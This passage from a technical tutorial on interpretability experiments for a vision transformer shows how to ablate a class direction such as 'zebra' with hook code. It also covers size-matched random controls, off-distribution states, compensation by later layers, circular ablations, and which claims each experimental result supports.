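The direction removed should be the one the projection uses. With the final normalization, this is the centred prototype multiplied entry by entry by the learned scale γ, with the mean of the product subtracted. The code below continues the earlier examples and should run inside `torch.no_grad()`. `usual` is the average of `out[:, 1:] @ u` at the same block over a few hundred other images, so the code sets the class component to its average rather than to zero.

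```python
w = model.norm.weight * (model.head.weight[label] - model.head.weight.mean(0))
u = w - w.mean()
u = u / u.norm()                              # class direction

r = torch.randn_like(u)
r = r - r.mean() - (r @ u) * u
r = r / r.norm()                              # random direction

def run(direction, block):
    def hook(module, args, out):
        size = out[:, 1:] @ u - usual         # excess class component per token
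        out = out.clone()
        out[:, 1:] -= size[..., None] * direction
        return out
    handle = model.blocks[block].register_forward_hook(hook)
    logits = model(image)[0]
    handle.remove()
    return logits[label] - logits.mean()
```

`run(u, 7)` removes the zebra component after block 8, and `run(r, 7)` moves every token just as far in a random direction. `run(u, 11)` changes only the image tokens after the last block, so in a [CLS] classifier it must return exactly the unmodified value. If it doesn't, the code is changing something else.

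The edit along a random direction should move the token as far as removing its class component does. If a token has length 11 and a cosine of 0.2 with the class direction, its class component has length 2.2, but its component along a random direction typically has length of only about 11/√768 = 0.4. If we just removed each component, the class direction would look important simply because removing its component changes the token more.

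Prototypes of other classes are a stricter control than random directions, because later layers may be sensitive to class directions in general. The control should include similar and dissimilar classes. If moving the tokens along the horse prototype lowers the zebra logit as much as removing the zebra component does, the network may use a general "hoofed animal" component at this depth.

Swapping states between photographs needs well-matched pairs, because a patch that shows a zebra's leg in one image may show sky in the other. Huang and Chang avoided this problem by aligning their objects with the patch grid. With photographs, one option is to edit a single image so that only the animal changes.

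### What equal-sized disturbances reveal

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) shows how much difference a control of this kind can make. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process the patches in sequence while updating a running state. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one attention or Mamba layer at a time with its average over 256 images and measured the loss in accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

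For the control, they took the change that this replacement makes and shuffled its channels. The shuffled change has the same length and is added at the same place, but is unrelated to what the layer computed. They call the extra damage from the real replacement, compared with the shuffled one, the content effect.

In the smallest MambaVision, the average content effect was practically zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. The average replacement lowered this network's accuracy by 0.34 points, but a meaningless disturbance of the same size did about the same damage. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like a small contribution from each layer. Kousar and Zia also tested two attention-only networks. Content effects reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, a standard ViT, and 1.0 point in Swin-T, so the method does detect content when it matters.

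A test of class directions needs more than one random control, because in Kousar and Zia's experiments the damage from different shuffles of the same change had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points per layer. They averaged ten shuffles. Comparisons between layers also need a separate control at each position, because in MambaVision a disturbance of a given relative size did several times more damage at the attention layers than at the Mamba layers.

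They also recorded the rank of the correct class, which stays the same when all logits grow or shrink together. In MambaVision, some layers had small content effects on the log-probability of the correct class, but the controls reproduced almost all of the drop in its rank. The content of these layers seems to affect the network's confidence more than its evidence for the class. Reporting the rank alongside the logit would reveal the same pattern in a test of class directions.

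### States that the network never produces

An intervention can change the prediction by creating a state that no image would produce. Suppose a neuron activates only when the first entry of a token exceeds 3, and then raises the zebra logit. If that entry never exceeds 2 on real images, the neuron doesn't affect the network's normal behaviour. An experimenter who raises the entry to 5 will still see the zebra logit rise, and may conclude that the network uses this entry to detect zebras.

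*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often push states outside their natural distribution. In some of its constructed examples, the intervention activates a hidden pathway like this one, which produces the behaviour the experimenter expected. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a state can work through a normally dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common that is.

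One precaution is to measure how unusual the changed state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

where a is the changed state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of unmodified states. The library flags states with a distance above 2. It treats a flagged state as harmful if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference that the experiment studies.

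A threshold of 2 would not work for a complete ViT-B state, at least without rescaling, because ordinary Gaussian states in 768 dimensions lie about √768 = 27.7 from the mean. A better threshold would be, say, the 99th percentile of the distances for unmodified states from new images.

Swapped tokens pass this test easily because each one comes from a real image. The combination can still be unnatural, as when a token from a zebra's flank is placed in the middle of a kitchen. Measuring each token's distance separately doesn't detect this, so it helps to run both removal and swapping. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

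The replacement value matters too. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use pairs of inputs from opposite classes to place all replacement values for a component on one scale. On this scale, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the other input, and 0 is the midpoint. They developed the scale for language models that judge statements as true or false, but it applies equally well to a pair of photographs.

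Suppose a neuron's coefficient is 6 on a zebra photograph and 2 on a matching horse photograph. On a scale where the zebra's value is 1 and the horse's is −1, the neutral midpoint is a coefficient of 4. Setting the coefficient to zero gives −2, well past the horse's value. If the neuron's average over ImageNet is 1, using that average instead gives −1.5. For the choice between zebra and horse, both replacements add evidence against the zebra rather than simply removing information. Testing several values along the scale shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at extreme values.

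### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can have little effect because later layers make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a language model. After an attention layer was removed, later attention layers changed their contributions, which partly restored the output. Some MLP layers that normally cancel part of the removed layer's contribution also cancelled less. The removal still changed the output, but much less than it would have without these responses.

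*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds similar, though imperfect and noisy, compensation for single attention heads. This compensation can hide components that are critical by other measures.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that no new mechanism becomes active in such cases. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to a logit, and neuron B subtracts 1 in response to A's output. Removing A eliminates both the 3 it added and the 1 that B subtracted, so the logit falls by only 2. B appears to have compensated for a third of the loss, but it only stopped subtracting.

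To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a few important neurons in four language models and measured the contributions of later components. Of the 81 components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, rather than staying flat and then jumping, as they would if they switched on only after a loss. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. That share may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also confirmed the linear relationship only within the range of natural values.

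A small effect from removing one component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Removing groups of components is more informative. When Kousar and Zia replaced all the attention layers or all the Mamba layers of a MambaVision network at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the effects of replacing each layer alone. Disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the layers computed. For pairs of neighbouring layers, however, disturbances that matched both the size of the two changes and the alignment between them reproduced most of the extra damage, so group removals need their own controls.

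In the zebra test, removing the zebra component from every image token at once prevents the other tokens from supplying it. Later blocks may still rebuild it from features for stripes and hooves, so a second version of the test would remove it again after each of blocks 9, 10 and 11. If the zebra logit falls only in the second version, the network uses the zebra direction somewhere after block 8 but does not need it at block 8.

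### When an ablation confirms only the arithmetic

If someone uses direct logit attribution to pick the heads that add most to the "zebra" logit and then removes them, the logit will almost inevitably fall, because the heads were chosen for how much they add to it. For a head in the last attention layer, the attribution already predicts most of the drop.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* addresses this objection in language models. It studies questions whose answer depends on one sentence in a long text, and selects attention heads that use that sentence to raise the logit of the correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Removing random heads instead left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402.

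Removing random heads doesn't answer the circularity objection, because most of them add little to the correct answer. The study therefore also removed heads that contribute strongly to the answer, but mostly from other parts of the text. Performance stayed close to the original level. Losing a large contribution to the answer's logit was evidently not enough to cause the collapse, so the source of the contribution mattered. In a further check, removing the top heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts intact.

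A ViT version could select heads by what they carry from the object's patches to [CLS], and compare them with heads that contribute just as much from the background. It should also compare the actual drop in the logit with the drop predicted by attribution. If the two are equal, the experiment confirms only that the sum was correct. A larger drop than predicted suggests additional effects through later layers, and a smaller one suggests compensation.

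Removing a class component from image tokens is less circular, because the head doesn't take those tokens as input and the projection doesn't determine how the final logit changes. For [CLS], the test becomes more circular as it moves closer to the output. For example, removing the zebra component from [CLS] after block 12 lowers the zebra logit by definition.

Deletion tests are not circular in this way, but they remove whole patches and can't show which direction in a token mattered.

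### What each result supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about neural networks should be stated in causal terms, and they distinguish three kinds of evidence. Observations support claims about what occurs together. Interventions support claims about the average effect of a change under the tested conditions. Claims about what would have happened in a particular case need evidence about that case. Class projection is an observational technique, so it provides only the first kind of evidence.

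For the zebra test, the possible results support these claims:

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the class component lowers the logit more than random directions and other prototypes do | The network uses this component at this block, for images like those tested | Whether it is the main route to the prediction |
| All directions of equal size lower the logit equally | The block is sensitive to disturbance | Whether the class component matters at all |
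| Removing the component has no effect, but swapping the whole token does | The network uses the token through other directions | Which directions those are |
| Changing one token has no effect, but changing all of them does | Several tokens hold the same information, or each contributes a little | How much each token contributes |
| Neither removal nor swapping has an effect, even for all image tokens | No sign that the prediction depends on the image tokens at this block | Whether later layers compensated |

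The last row supports a firm conclusion of no effect only where the architecture guarantees that there is none, as it does after the last block. Elsewhere, reporting a confidence interval for the effect is more useful than saying the effect was not significant, because the interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

These results are averages, so a component can matter overall and still be irrelevant to a particular photograph, perhaps because the zebra's outline alone was enough for the model to classify it. Showing that the component matters for that photograph requires running the intervention on it. If the prediction then changes from "zebra" to "horse", the component was necessary for that prediction under that replacement value, but the result may differ for another photograph.
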